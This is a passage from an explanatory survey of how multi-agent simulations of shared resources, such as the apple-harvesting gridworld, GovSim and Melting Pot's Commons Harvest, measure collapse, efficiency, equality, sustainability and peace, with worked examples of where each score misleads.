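# Measuring collapse, survival and sustainability in common-pool resource simulations with AI agents

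## Shared resources in simulation and the quantities that can be measured

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and that shrinks as each user takes from it. Fisheries, forests, groundwater basins and irrigation systems are the usual examples. *Beyond Markets and States*, the Nobel lecture of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), compares such resources to private goods such as food, which also shrink with use, and to public goods such as national defence, which are also hard to keep people from using.

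AI researchers have built small simulations of shared resources, put groups of AI agents in charge of them, and scored the results on measures such as survival, efficiency, equality and sustainability. Studies sometimes use the same name for different calculations, and a low score can have several causes.

### Stock, regrowth and the incentive to take more

In a fishery, the stock is the amount of fish in the water. Harvesting lowers it and regrowth raises it, and regrowth depends on how many fish the harvest left behind. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) use a simple version of this process in GovSim, their simulation for language models. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that maximum. If the group takes 50 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons double and the lake is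 full again. Fifty tons is therefore the full lake's sustainable harvest limit, the most the group can take in a month without lowering the next month's stock. It is also the lake's maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace indefinitely.

Split equally, that limit allows each fisher 10 tons. If one fisher takes 11, 49 tons remain and the lake starts the next month at 98. To fill it again, the group must hold that month's catch to 48 tons, two fewer than usual. If they share the cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, which leaves the fisher who took the extra ton 0.6 tons ahead and each of the other four 0.4 tons behind. If all five take an extra ton, the lake starts the next month at 90 and they must cut their joint catch by 10 tons to restore it, so each fisher gains one ton and then gives up two, for a net loss of one ton.

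Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) write in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that economic theory predicts users will keep taking as long as their own share of the added cost is smaller than their own gain. Understanding this does not solve the problem for any one user, because a user who holds back alone gives up the harvest and still bears the cost of what the others take.

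In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin concluded from this reasoning that the users of a pasture open to all inevitably ruin it. Many readers inferred that only outside control could save a shared resource. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find a small set detailed enough to compare. Of the 44 groups of inshore fishers in that set, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a given place and how they had to limit the harvest, while 11 had no organisation at all. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Ostrom does not claim that users always succeed, and many groups have failed. Government control can also fail. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) cites the northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador, which collapsed in the early 1990s under a national government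 that restricted catches too little and subsidised new vessels. In Maine, by contrast, lobster fishers imposed strong limits on themselves.

### From laboratory games to apple-picking agents

Field cases differ in many ways at once, so Ostrom and others also studied the problem in the laboratory. In their early design, eight people each divided a set of tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared market whose return depended on how much everyone invested in it. The group earned the most when it put 36 tokens in the shared market. Game theory predicted that players who each pursued their own earnings would together invest 64, and people who could not talk to one another invested even more. Talking face to face raised joint earnings greatly, although nothing enforced the promises people made. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own fines earned 90 per cent of the best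 possible return.

In that game, no stock carried over from one round to the next, so overuse only lowered earnings and the resource could not collapse. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, including Ostrom, added a spatial layout and a resource that changed over time. Five participants steered avatars around a shared grid of 20 by 50 cells, half of which started with a token worth one cent. An empty cell was more likely to produce a new token if more of its neighbours held one, and once the group had taken the last token, none grew back. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, ran a later version on a 29 by 29 grid with 210 tokens and four-minute periods. He varied how much of the board participants could see and whether they could exchange text messages beforehand.

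The apple gridworld of Perolat and colleagues builds on these human games. A gridworld is a board of cells on which agents move one step at a time. The agents in this one collect apples, which regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents take every apple in a patch, none regrow there until the episode ends and the board resets. The gridworld differs most clearly from the human games in how punishment works. Participants in some of those games could pay a fee to fine someone, whereas the artificial agents can fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps.

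### Two kinds of simulation

The gridworld agents learn by reinforcement learning. They start with random actions and, over many episodes, adjust their behaviour towards whatever brings them more reward. They are not told what cooperation is, and no single action stands for it, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games each player chooses "cooperate" or "defect" from a table. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, observe that in richer settings people and agents make elementary choices, such as stepping forward or turning left, and that only the whole sequence amounts to cooperation or defection. A game of this sort is called a sequential social dilemma, a term from a 2017 paper by Joel Leibo and colleagues. It unfolds over many steps, individual and group interests conflict in it, and cooperation is a course of behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot count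 defections by counting how many apples agents pick, because picking one may be harmless in a dense orchard but ruinous in a bare one.

GovSim and its successors are the other kind of simulation, which runs in rounds. Each language model reads a text description of the resource and chooses how much to harvest. In GovSim, the agents submit their amounts privately. The simulation then carries out all the harvests at once and makes the amounts public, after which the agents may talk. The models rely on their earlier training and on what they can infer from the instructions and conversation, rather than learning the game over thousands of episodes.

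Because every decision is a number, a researcher can compare it directly with the sustainable harvest limit. The agent must also read the prompt correctly and do the arithmetic, which was not required of an agent that learned only from the reward for collecting apples.

### Where a simulation stops and when a resource is lost

Every simulation has a horizon, the number of steps or rounds after which it stops. An episode of the apple gridworld lasts 1,000 steps, and a GovSim run lasts 12 months. The horizon limits any measure of duration, so a group whose lake would fail in month 13 gets the same survival time as a group whose lake would last indefinitely.

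Knowing when the game ends can also change what behaviour is sensible. Fish left in the lake after the final round are worth nothing to players who care only about their catch, so a group of such players does best to take everything when it knows the end is near. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues did not tell participants exactly how long a round would last. Janssen's later experiment showed the seconds remaining at the top of the screen, and participants used this information.

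Collapse is the point at which the stock can no longer regrow. In the gridworld and the human token games, it follows from the regrowth rule, because the chance of a new apple or token is zero when there are none nearby. It can also be partial, with one corner of the board bare and another still productive. GovSim adds a collapse threshold of 5 units out of 100, and a stock that falls below it is treated as permanently lost. Under the doubling rule alone, a lake with 4 tons in it, if left alone, would grow to 8, 16, 32 and 64 tons and be full after five months. Whether a GovSim run ends in collapse therefore depends partly on where the designers set the threshold.

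### Four things a score can describe

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a system in which agents have partly conflicting interests, and Piatti and colleagues repeat the point for GovSim. Both therefore report several measures, which cover the state of the resource, the amount harvested, the distribution of the harvest, and the behavior of the agents.

| What the score describes | Apple gridworld, Perolat and colleagues | GovSim, Piatti and colleagues |
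|---|---|---|
| State of the resource | No direct measure; the average moment of harvest ("sustainability") serves as an indirect sign | Survival time; share of runs that reach the horizon |
| Amount harvested | Total reward per step ("efficiency") | Harvest as a share of a reference harvest ("efficiency") |
| Distribution | One minus the Gini coefficient | One minus the Gini coefficient |
| Conduct | Average number of agents not in a time-out ("peace") | Percentage of individual harvest decisions above the sustainable harvest limit ("over-usage") |

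Other designs prioritize one kind of measure. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of gridworld tests, scores a population by the average reward of the agents under test, with inequality as an optional second measure.

A group can do well under one heading and badly under another. If five fishers each take 20 tons in the first month, they share the catch equally but empty the lake. If each takes only 5 tons a month, the lake lasts to the end of the simulation, but the group catches half of what it could have. If one fisher takes 50 tons every month, the lake stays healthy and the total catch is the largest that regrowth can sustain, but the other four fishers get nothing.

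Distribution is the heading on which the two families of simulation agree most closely, since both use the Gini coefficient. This is a standard measure of inequality that compares every agent's total with every other agent's. For N agents with total harvests R₁ to R_N, it adds up the absolute differences over all ordered pairs and divides by 2N times the group's total:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

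If three agents harvest 10, 20 and 30 units, the differences between pairs are 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 40. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 80. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 60, or 360. The Gini coefficient is about 0.22, and equality, defined as one minus the coefficient, is about 0.78.

Multiplying every harvest by the same factor doesn't change the equality score, so agents who collect 1, 2 and 3 units get the same 0.78 as agents who collect 10, 20 and 30. Equality therefore doesn't measure how well the group did. The minimum score depends on the size of the group. If one of three agents takes all 60 units, the coefficient is 240 divided by 360, or two thirds, so equality is still 0.33. With five agents the minimum is 0.2. A score of 0.3 is therefore impossible in a group of three and close to the minimum in a group of five.

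### Bad scores and failures to cooperate

A group can empty a shared resource by agreement, so an empty lake at the end of a simulation does not by itself show that the agents were greedy or unable to agree on restraint. In Janssen's experiment, groups that could exchange messages harvested more in total than groups that could not. They divided the board into territories, and many agreed to leave isolated tokens alone so that the resource could regrow. Most of them also agreed to get "crazy" in roughly the final 30 seconds and collect everything left on the screen. The board was empty because the participants had cooperated, but a measure based only on the final stock would count this as a failure.

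The regrowth rule also affects whether a resource survives. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* presents a model in which a high enough regrowth rate removes the dilemma, because even self-interested users preserve the resource indefinitely. Lower rates lead to depletion. A designer who slows regrowth can therefore make a surviving resource collapse without changing the users' motives. In the accompanying laboratory tests, favourable regrowth was necessary for good management but not sufficient.

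Results also depend on what participants can see and understand. Among Janssen's groups that could talk, those with a view of the whole board raised their harvest by about 52 tokens with each further period, against about 20 for those who could see only the six cells around them. Janssen suggests that people with a narrow view could not check whether others kept their promises. That is in one sense a failure of cooperation, but better information might have prevented it. Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses in simulations with 2024 language models to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a harvest on the group. An agent that misjudges how fast fish regrow can empty a lake it intends to preserve, and its survival time will be the same as that of an agent that never cared. On any measure, a researcher therefore needs to know more than the score before treating a bad result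 as evidence that the agents failed to cooperate.

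## Reinforcement-learning experiments: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Most of the measures researchers now use for shared resources in gridworlds come from the commons game, an apple-harvesting gridworld by Perolat and colleagues. In its best-known experiment, a group of learning agents first depletes the apples and then, with more training, keeps them growing until the end of the episode. Much of that recovery came from agents shooting one another with a beam, which left fewer of them picking apples at any moment, so whether the recovery looks like cooperation depends on the measure.

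### The commons game

Twelve agents share a map and learn at the same time. Each sees only a window that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At every step it chooses one of eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. Collecting an apple earns one point, and nothing else adds or subtracts points. The agents use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Each agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but even at the end of training it explores about one time in ten. Every agent learns independently, from its own observations and reward, and treats the other eleven as part of the environment.

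Regrowth depends on how many apples lie within two squares of an empty spot. With none, no apple ever returns. With one or two, the chance of a new apple is 0.01 per step, an average wait of 100 steps if nothing else changes. The chance rises to 0.05 (20 steps) with three or four apples and to 0.1 (10 steps) with more than four. Agents therefore slow regrowth well before they take the last apple. If they thin a patch until an empty spot has two apples nearby instead of five, that spot regrows ten times more slowly.

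The beam is five squares wide. A hit stops the target from picking apples during its 25-step time-out but deducts no points. The shooter gives up the apples it could have picked while chasing and aiming.

### What the four formulas count

For N agents in an episode of T steps, let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i. Perolat and colleagues define efficiency (U), equality (E), sustainability (S) and peace (P) as follows:

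$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}\right] \qquad E = 1 - G$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i\right] \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I_i(t)\right]}{T}$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over episodes, and G is the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals. The quantity tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a reward, and Iᵢ(t) is 1 if agent i is in a time-out at step t and 0 otherwise.

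Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step. Twelve agents who collect 600 apples in 1,000 steps score 0.6. The paper's text describes an average over players, but its formula divides by the number of steps, and later studies differ on which divisor they use. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) adopts the same measures but reports the average total per agent, which would be 50 for the same harvest.

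Because only apples bring points in this game, equality compares how many apples each agent picked.

Sustainability is the mean time step at which agents harvest. An agent that picks at a steady rate through all 1,000 steps averages about 500, while one that picks steadily until the orchard is bare at step 400 averages about 200.

Peace is the average number of agents in play. Its maximum is 12, and each hit subtracts 25 agent-steps from a total of 12,000. If the agents land 160 hits in an episode, they lose 4,000 agent-steps and peace falls to 8. Missed shots don't change the score, and a hit counts the same whether the agent is punishing overharvesting or driving off a rival.

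### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map where an agent moving at random sometimes takes every apple. The trained agent learned a nearly optimal route that let the apples regrow. The method could therefore teach an agent to take fewer apples now to harvest more later, at least when that agent received all the benefit.

With twelve agents, training passed through three phases. In the first, which the researchers call naivety, the agents spent about 900 episodes wandering and picking whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, so peace rose. All of this came from clumsiness, because agents that are not yet good at finding apples leave many behind and can score well on efficiency, sustainability and peace without restraint.

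The second phase, tragedy, began when the agents became good at finding dense patches. Each picked as fast as it could, so the orchard had no time to recover. At the low point, the apples ran out about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they acted at random. Someone who looked only at individual rewards would think the agents were forgetting how to play, although they had become much better at picking.

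From about episode 1,500, in the phase the researchers call maturity, efficiency and sustainability rose again and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. Peace fell over the same period. The agents had learned that hitting a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for the shooter, and they went on to fire when apples were increasingly plentiful.

### Why the recovery is ambiguous

An agent in a time-out picks nothing. If peace falls from 12 to 8, only eight agents pick at a time, and the orchard may survive even if each of them picks as greedily as before. Perolat and colleagues therefore put "solved" in quotation marks when they write that the agents "solved" the tragedy by reducing the effective population below what the environment could support. Wu attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

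When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, final sustainability was considerably lower and the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. This supports the view that tagging mattered, but the comparison cannot show how it helped, because a beam can both reduce the number of agents harvesting and let an agent guard a patch. An agent with a patch to itself has the same reason to leave apples for later as the agent that trained alone.

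A further experiment gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a smaller part of the map, drive others out of it and keep a healthy stock of apples there. It collected more apples than the agents without a beam, which generally depleted the much larger area left to them. The agent with the beam showed restraint, but it had made its part of the commons private.

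Walls made such exclusion easier. The researchers gave all twelve agents the beam again and compared four maps, three with walled regions and one without inner walls. Where each region had a single entrance, equality fell, because the first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on one single-entrance map, but never did on another, where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples. Adding entrances or removing the inner walls eliminated this advantage. A rise in sustainability can thus come with a large drop in equality, and the layout of the map affects the size of that drop.

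The recovery may also depend on details of the set-up. Wu recreated the game from open-source code with ten agents, the same basic learning method and a time-out beam. Without any further mechanism, the average harvest peaked near 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50. Mean harvest time dropped from about 480 to about 260, and Wu reports no later recovery. These agents could see only five squares around them, compared with 20 squares ahead in the original. This may have made it harder to guard a territory, but *Gossip Agents* does not test that explanation.

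### Testing whether a game is a dilemma

A depleted orchard is evidence of a failure of cooperation only if individual and group interests conflict in the game. A gridworld has no payoff table that would show such a conflict directly, so Perolat and colleagues used a diagram that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced for choices between two options in large groups.

To draw a Schelling diagram for a gridworld, researchers obtain two sets of complete policies, such as cooperative and defecting ones. They run episodes with every mix of the two types and record the average return of each. One curve shows the average return for a cooperator and the other shows it for a defector, both plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate.

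Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, defined a formal test for reading the diagram. An agent must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it cooperates among defectors. It must also be tempted to defect by greed or fear. Greed means that defecting earns more than cooperating when most others cooperate, and fear means that it earns more when most others defect.

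Suppose that each of five agents earns 100 if all cooperate and 20 if all defect. The game has greed if a lone defector among four cooperators earns 120, more than the 100 it would earn by cooperating. It has fear if a lone cooperator among four defectors earns 5, less than the 20 it would earn by defecting too. If a resource collapses in a game with fear but no greed, the agents may have depleted it because each expected the others to defect, even though none would have gained by defecting if the rest had cooperated.

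Hughes and colleagues applied the test to Harvest, their version of the commons game. They changed the environment so that some agents, the cooperators, could not gather apples where few were left, and the resulting diagram met the conditions. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the test in *SocialJax*, a suite of gridworlds that run quickly on graphics processors. They took cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. Their results on the Harvest maps show fear, meaning that an agent does better to defect if some others defect, but better to cooperate if all the others cooperate. On the open map, one defector is enough to hurt everyone badly, because it takes the last apple in a patch. On a map with two separate rooms, it takes more than one, because a lone defector that strips the first room must still find its way into the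 second.

Perolat and colleagues used the diagram to compare tagging with not tagging, rather than restraint with overharvesting. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent got a higher return by tagging, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium (a state in which no agent gains by switching alone) had all twelve tagging. The average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Some tagging protected the orchard, but individual incentives led to more tagging than was best for the group.

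The curves come from trained policies, so the outcome of the test depends on those policies as well as on the rules. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) showed this in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, using a simulated water tank. Four controllers each open or shut a valve, and the tank refills by a constant amount per step. The researchers labelled policies as defecting if they kept the valve shut less than 25 per cent of the time and as cooperative if they did so more than 35 per cent of the time. They drew a diagram for each of seven learning algorithms, and six of the diagrams met the conditions for a dilemma. The seventh did not, because the controllers in that algorithm learn to send messages to their neighbours and had no incentive to defect.

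A group just above the researchers' threshold for cooperation, which was keeping the valve shut 35 per cent of the time, could still run out of water. In the tests, the tank started with 0.5 units and gained 0.055 per step, while four open valves together drew 0.1 per step. Four controllers that each kept the valve shut exactly 35 per cent of the time would draw 0.065 per step on average and empty the tank in about 50 steps, half the length of an episode.

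### Harvest with fines

The name "Harvest" covers games with noticeably different rules. The table gives the chance per step that an apple returns in three versions.

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

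With one apple nearby, the average wait for another is 100 steps in the first version, 200 in the second and 1,000 in the third. The same picking habits can therefore sustain the orchard in one version and destroy it in another, so raw scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

Hughes and colleagues also changed the beam. In their version, each hit takes 50 points from the target and one point from the shooter but removes nobody from play, so sustainability can no longer rise simply because part of the group is in a time-out.

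Their five agents learned from a reward that included a dislike of unequal outcomes. The formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If agent i receives rᵢ, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The first penalty applies when others are ahead, and the second when the agent itself is ahead. The researchers compare them to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With those values, an agent with 10 points among four agents with 20 each loses 50 points of utility, while an agent with 20 points among four with 10 each loses half a point. Because agents in a gridworld collect rewards at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards count for less.

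In Harvest, giving all five agents the guilt term improved the results only slightly. The envy term improved them much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined others as they overharvested, which taught them to stop. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the signal so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting.

The researchers describe this success as grossly inefficient because of the huge losses to fines. Each hit takes 51 points from the group, as much as 51 apples bring in. They therefore reported apple consumption separately from collective return. Efficiency sums all rewards, including fines, so it can be poor even when the orchard is healthy and apple consumption is high. In the 2017 game, only apples affected the score, so apple consumption and collective return were the same.

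### Harvest timing on different scales

Mean harvest time is hard to interpret without knowing the episode's length. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) expressed the time each apple was harvested as a share of the episode, so perfectly even harvesting scores 0.5 however long the episode is. Their selfish agents scored 0.1, which is a mean harvest time of step 100 in a 1,000-step episode. If the group harvested at a steady rate until the apples ran out, that happened by about step 200.

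The study placed one selfish learner with four agents that received an extra reward for matching its behaviour. In one version, the researchers told the imitators to match the number of other apples near each apple picked, up to three. An agent that picks only from dense clusters scores high on this count, which measures how the agent picks rather than how its picking affects the orchard. In another version, the imitators learned for themselves which actions helped or hurt them. In both versions, sustainability first fell and then recovered, because the selfish learner found that its greed hurt it when the imitators copied it. The recovery was faster and stronger with the prescribed count. Eccles and colleagues note that the group with learned imitation still came relatively close to exhausting the apples.

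Researchers still use harvest timing as a main measure of cooperation. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), twelve agents play Harvest while the experimenters rescale or shift the rewards during training. These changes would alter the sum of rewards even if behaviour stayed the same, but not the average time at which agents collect apples. The episodes last only 250 steps, so harvesting at a steady rate gives a mean harvest time of about 125, which would indicate early depletion in the 1,000-step game. With fixed rewards, two methods in which neighbouring agents reward or penalise each other did best. Most of the tested reward changes disrupted the method that uses tokens of a fixed size, but the one that adapts its incentives to differences between the agents' rewards remained effective.

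Harvest timing and quantity can also vary separately. Wu added reputations to the commons game, so that agents form opinions of the others they see and each agent's training reward includes its own reputation. When agents kept their opinions to themselves, different training runs ended with similar numbers of apples but very different mean harvest times. All versions with reputation yielded more than 110 apples per agent, over twice the final figure without it. Part of this gain follows directly from the design, which rewarded restraint during training. An agent loses reputation if others see it take one of the last two apples in view and gains reputation by leaving such an apple alone. A perfect reputation is worth one point per step, as much as an apple, although Wu's efficiency measure counts only the apples.

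The four measures are also used in games where depletion works differently. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a study in which language models write policies for gridworld agents, reports efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace for the game Gathering, where apples return every 25 steps. Agents can waste time fighting over the apples but cannot destroy the supply, so a low sustainability score in this game would not mean that the resource had collapsed.

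### Equality among agents that deplete the orchard

Equality often says little about restraint in Harvest. Eccles and colleagues found that it stayed high throughout training, including the period when the agents were exhausting the apples. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, give a clear example. They compared four kinds of agents, in groups of two:

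| Training reward | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Average reward of the group | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own reward only | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The selfish agents had the highest equality and left hardly any apples at the end of the episode. Their efficiency of 0.49 over 1,000 steps is 490 points, and their equality of 0.99 means that the two agents' totals differed by about five points. They depleted the orchard at almost exactly the same rate. The agents with combined preferences collected nearly 50% more, at a steady pace, but their equality was slightly lower. Wei and colleagues conclude that equality may be easy to achieve in this game.

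The comparison used only one random seed, so the order of the methods could change in a repeat. In particular, inequity aversion came last, below plain selfishness, although it had helped in the five-agent experiments of Hughes and colleagues. The equality formula divides by N − 1 instead of N, as the original 2017 formula did, so the score can reach zero when one agent takes everything. For two agents, a score of 0.88 on this scale corresponds to 0.94 on the original one.

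Agents with the same abilities easily reach high equality when none can keep the others out, so equality becomes informative when agents can exclude one another, as on the walled maps. In Wu's experiments, sharing opinions across the whole population gave the highest efficiency and sustainability but lower equality than keeping opinions private. Wu suggests that everyone then targeted agents with bad reputations, who spent more time in time-outs and had little chance to restore their standing. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality.

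Efficient groups can also be equal. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests current language models as agents in a Harvest variant and plots average return against the Gini coefficient. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions, though none of the models fully resolved the dilemma.

### Counting the apples that remain

None of the four original metrics measures the stock itself. For Harvest, Guo and colleagues added a count of the apples remaining on the map, which clearly separates selfish from cooperative training. On the open map, agents trained on individual rewards left about one apple, while those trained on a shared reward left about 24.

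A high count of remaining apples can also mean that agents are leaving food unpicked. Agents whose training penalised them unless nearly all the reward went to others left the most apples, about 38, but had a return of only about 255, compared with about 420 for agents trained on the shared reward. Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, and warn that the count stays high even if nobody harvests.

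The apple count is therefore most useful alongside a measure of the harvest. A low return suggests depletion if few apples remain, and too little harvesting if many do. Return alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Melting Pot, the source of most of the SocialJax maps, has the same limitation because it scores agents by their average reward.

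## Melting Pot tests with unfamiliar partners: scoring by average return

In the original commons game, researchers measured how agents behaved with their training partners. Such a group can do well because its members have adapted to one another, so its results may not hold when unfamiliar agents join. DeepMind's Melting Pot therefore tests trained agents with agents they have never met.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, explain the idea with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so it needs them to drive well in both cases, including among drivers they never encountered in development.

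### How a test works

In Melting Pot, a substrate is the physical part of a game (the map, the objects and the rules). Researchers first train a group of agents, the focal population, on a substrate, using any method and for as long as they like. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their baseline agents for a billion steps.

The designers separately train a background population of bots, which the focal agents do not meet during training. The designers often add rewards or penalties to give these bots a particular habit. For example, a bot that loses points whenever it fires its beam learns not to fire it.

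A test scenario combines a substrate with a set of bots. The tester fills some of the places with randomly drawn focal agents and the rest with bots, then runs the game without further training. In resident mode the focal agents outnumber the bots, which usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode the bots are the majority, and the focal agents often have to pick up the habits of an established group. The 2021 version also had a universalization mode, in which copies of a single agent filled every place.

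The tester draws agents at random, so a population cannot rely on a fixed division of labour. If one agent guards an orchard and four only harvest, a draw may contain several guards or none. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents the Concordia Contest, which applies Melting Pot's emphasis on generalisation to agents built on language models.

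### Focal per-capita return

The score starts from the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents. If F is the set of m focal agents in a scenario and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, then

$$\bar{R}_F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Five focal agents that collect 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 apples have a focal per-capita return of 50, however many the bots collect. The formula does not include how many apples are left on the map, when a patch dies, or how the agents divide the harvest.

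Rewards differ greatly from game to game, so the designers rescale each result between the worst and best agents in their baseline experiments:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R}_F - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{best}} - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the worst agent averages 10 apples and the best 60, a return of 50 becomes a score of 0.8. A later method that beats every baseline scores above 1.

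The designers intended an agent that acts at random to set the bottom of the scale and an "exploiter" to set the top. The exploiter trains directly on the test scenario, including its bots, to maximise its own reward. This often works, but in one Commons Harvest scenario the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The best of the other baselines then sets the top of the scale and scores 1 even if it played badly, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that such scores look artificially high. Scores can also mislead when the random agent does very badly, as in the game Coins, where every trained agent seemed strong by comparison although none had learned to cooperate.

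### Three versions of Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest is Melting Pot's version of the apple game. Its apples regrow at the same slow rates as in Guo and colleagues' version, from 0.025 per step with three or more apples nearby to 0.001 with one. An agent alone has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but with rivals around, it does better to take the apple than to risk losing it.

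On the Open map, anyone can reach any patch. Both test scenarios place five focal agents with two bots that overharvest. In one scenario the bots are quick to fire their beams and good at dodging, and in the other they never fire. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the focal agents should harvest sustainably and zap any bot that comes too close to a patch.

The Closed map puts the apples in rooms with a single entrance, which one agent can defend. In two of the four scenarios, the bots are pacifists that overharvest. In the other two, they fire at other agents, and they harvest sustainably if they gain control of a room.

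The Partnership map has two entrances to the apples, so two agents must each guard one and rely on the other not to take too much. In one scenario, a single focal agent joins six bots that guard their own entrance and harvest with restraint, and it must do the same alongside a partner it has never met. Other scenarios use more aggressive bots, or pacifist bots that overharvest.

### How a group can score well by shutting others out

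Exclusion also occurred on the walled maps of the original commons game, but Melting Pot's score does not count any excluded bots. In the following example, which uses invented figures, five focal agents and two bots share an orchard, and an episode can go in one of four ways.

| What happens | Each focal agent's apples | Each bot's apples | Total | Focal per-capita return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
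| All seven share a steady harvest | 60 | 60 | 420 | 60 |
| The focal agents drive off the bots and share a steady harvest | 80 | 0 | 400 | 80 |
| One focal agent drives off everyone else | 400 for one, 0 for the other four | 0 | 400 | 80 |
| The focal agents drive off the bots and strip the orchard by the midpoint | 80 | 0 | 400 | 80 |

Driving off the bots lowers the total harvest by 20 apples but raises the focal return by a third. The last three cases get the same score, although in one of them four focal agents get nothing and in another the orchard is dead halfway through.

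The score is still some evidence of restraint, because a group that depletes the orchard early usually earns less. Among the baselines of Agapiou and colleagues, agents trained on a shared reward did best on the Open and Partnership maps, although such agents did worse than selfish ones across the whole suite. Excluding the bots can also protect the resource when they overharvest, and may then increase the total harvest. That reasoning does not apply in one Partnership test, where the bots harvest sustainably if they get in, yet the designers note that the focal agents do better by keeping them out.

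Agapiou and colleagues describe the Closed scenarios as if exclusion were the best available solution, but acknowledge that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms and get just as high a total with less inequality. They had never seen agents learn to do so, and they write that even if agents did, the scoring would not really reward them, because it is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players".

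The designers kept a single measure because the suite has more than 50 substrates, and many plausible alternatives fail on some of them. For instance, the total reward of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game. The designers suggest two secondary measures for judging whether agents are fit for practical use: the background population's average return, which would reveal harm to outsiders, and inequality among the background agents.

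Leibo and colleagues tried both measures in visitor-mode scenarios. Focal agents that had trained on a shared reward usually raised the bots' average return, with little effect on equality among them. Exceptions included cooking and chemistry games in which these agents had not learned the task and so made poor partners. Neither measure covers the division of rewards within the focal group or the state of the apples.

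### Advantage Alignment and its score of 1.63

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report a well-known result on the Open map in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Their best agent averaged 1.63 over the two scenarios, with 1.78 against the bots that fire and 1.48 against the pacifists. No other method in the comparison averaged more than 0.94.

The method changes what an agent learns from its own experience. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average prospects in that situation. Advantage Alignment adds a term that involves the other players' advantages:

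$$A_t^{i*} = A_t^i + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^i\right)\sum_{j \neq i}A_t^j$$

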